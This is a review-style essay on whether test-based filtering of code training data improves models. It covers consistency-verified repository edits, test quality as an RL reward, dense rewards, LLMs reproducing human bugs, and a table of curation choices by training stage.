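No team seems to have repeated the OpenThoughts comparison exactly, but three papers from 2026 bear on it.

The trial closest to scraped files is in *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026). The researchers trained models to write tests for source files from mature public repositories, and assumed that whatever each file did was correct. To check whether this assumption hurt, they filtered the data for correctness and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on what was left. The remaining test files were much better but fewer and less varied, and the model didn't improve significantly. This result is useful for curating files from well-kept projects, but it is weak evidence about the rest of GitHub, where more files are wrong.

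Shen and colleagues dropped tests altogether for repository work. A strong model first makes a change to a randomly chosen function after a vague prompt, and then writes a description of the change in the style of a pull request. In a second attempt, it sees only the description and tries to make the same change. The score is the share of the first change's lines that reappear in the second:

*r* = |*P*₂ ∩ *P*₁| / |*P*₁|

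where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of changed lines. An example with *r* = 1 counts as fully verified, and one with *r* = 0 as unverified. At the amounts of data they tried, how strictly they selected on *r* made very little difference to the trained agent. Their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, which was level with strong open models of a similar kind, and they put the cost at a twenty-sixth of reinforcement learning's for the same performance.

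But *r* measures whether a model can repeat its own change, and both attempts can contain the same bug. The experiment therefore shows that a stricter consistency check didn't help, but it doesn't directly compare tested with untested code.

*Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) gives the opposite result for code that the data-writing model doesn't know. The researchers trained a model on generated problems and answers about particular codebases. Without the filter on problems and answers, pass@1 fell by 16.1% on one codebase and 7.0% on another, but by 1.9% and 2.5% on the other two. They attribute the large drops to the data-writing model's mistakes about repository-specific functions, which the filter would have removed. Filtering probably helps most when the source of the code is least reliable.

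### When the tests are the reward

A curator can't skip the tests in reinforcement learning, since they decide the reward. He, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems twice, changing only the tests. On the same 105 LiveCodeBench problems, training with the older TACO tests lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 37.0% and raised pass@10 from 56.2% to 57.1%. Training with HardTests raised pass@1 to 39.4% and pass@10 to 64.8%. The HardTests gain in pass@10 is about nine problems, which is easier to believe than the one-problem gain in pass@1.

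*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also reports that more varied tests gave better rewards because they accepted fewer faulty programs. Wrong generated tests still rejected correct solutions. Chambon and colleagues found that when their filter removed tests that rejected correct programs, some wrong programs passed again.

The same 2026 paper compared all-or-nothing rewards with "dense" ones, which rise in steps. Dense rewards gave better LiveCodeBench results with both the paper's own tests and the CodeContests+ tests. Partial credit handles wrong tests more gently than a pass threshold does. A threshold of 0.8 puts a correct leap-year function and the faulty one into the training data with equal weight. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the faulty function earns 7/8 and the correct one earns 1, so training still favours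 the correct one, provided the test for 1900 exists and is right. In repository tasks, where a missing requirement can fail a good repair outright, better tests also raised scores by a few points in the SWE-Gym runs.

### Models copy bugs

The studies above mostly test whether wrong answers lower benchmark scores. A more direct worry about scraped code is that a model will repeat the specific bugs in its training data.

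In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code. They used bugs confined to a single statement, such as a wrong operator or variable, for which they knew both the faulty line and the fix. Codex helped avoid some of these bugs, but it wrote the faulty line up to twice as often as the fix.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) repeated the exercise with seven models, including GPT-4, Code Llama and StarCoder. Each model completed code at places where developers had once made a mistake. On average, the models wrote about 151 correct and 149 buggy completions. GPT-4 got 12.3% of these completions right, compared with 29.9% for ordinary code. Of the models' bugs, 44% were identical to the developers' original bugs.

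A model can write the same bug as an existing file without having copied it. A model that has never seen a particular calendar library could still write `year % 4 == 0`, because it is an easy mistake to make and thousands of other files contain it. Both studies also chose places where people had already made mistakes, so their rates don't apply to ordinary code. These models are old, and newer ones presumably make fewer such mistakes.

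Neither study tested whether a filter would help, which would require removing the buggy files, training again and counting the bugs in the generated code. The results do suggest that a bug that appears in many files is more likely to come back in generated code than one that appears once. Removing widespread faulty patterns, or replacing old files with their fixed versions, should therefore do more good than testing each file in isolation.

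### What the scores leave out

Almost all of this evidence concerns answers that a strong model wrote to stated problems. A curator can replace a faulty answer by asking the model for another, but there may be nothing similar to replace a discarded scraped file. Tests for scraped files are also more likely to be wrong, because the files usually lack a specification. UnitCoder's trial used scraped functions, but its testing step both selected and repaired code, so the trial doesn't show how strict selection should be.

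The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong programs. Gureja and colleagues used MBPP's original tests, not the extended ones, and DeepMind's hand check showed that HumanEval's tests are weak too. If looser filtering teaches a model to write subtle bugs more often, a benchmark with weak tests will count many of the buggy programs as correct.

Even a small effect of this kind could reverse a result. Suppose a model trained on strictly filtered data passes 40% of a benchmark's problems, but 10% of its passing programs are wrong, so it really solves 36%. A model trained with a looser threshold passes 41%, but if 13% of its passing programs are wrong, it really solves only 35.7%. Nobody appears to have checked for this by running the models from threshold experiments against much stronger tests. Until someone does, the preference for thresholds of 0.6 to 0.8 is based on benchmark scores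 alone, and a curator who cares most about subtle bugs has a reason to stay stricter.

Most of the trained models were also small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may gain more from correct examples, as the 32-billion-parameter OpenThoughts model did, but nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the leading models.

### Choosing by training stage

The evidence is weakest for pretraining. The loose syntax and linting filters behind SwallowCode brought small gains, and no published trial compares tested with untested files at that scale. Xing and colleagues found that the set of samples that help a model most keeps changing during pretraining and stabilises only in the later stages, so one fixed rule may not suit the whole run. The choices below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

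| Training stage | Code that a curator can test | Code that a curator can't test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Drop files that don't parse, and replace files that their maintainers later fixed. Don't require passing tests. | Keep | Weak, with no direct trial of test filtering |
| Fine-tuning on code alone | Fix the mix of problems first. Require every test if the expected outputs are trustworthy. Otherwise use about eight varied tests and a threshold near 0.7. Check security separately. | Use a strong model as judge | Moderate, mainly from 7-billion-parameter models |
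| Fine-tuning on long reasoning | Prefer a passing answer for each problem, but keep hard problems that have none | Keep if the problem is clear | Conflicting |
| Reinforcement learning on contest problems | Strengthen the tests, remove wrong ones and give partial credit | Drop the problem | Moderate, from small models |
| Reinforcement learning on repository tasks | Audit the tests against the issue, and add missing requirements to the issue text | Drop the task | Moderate, with gains of a few points |
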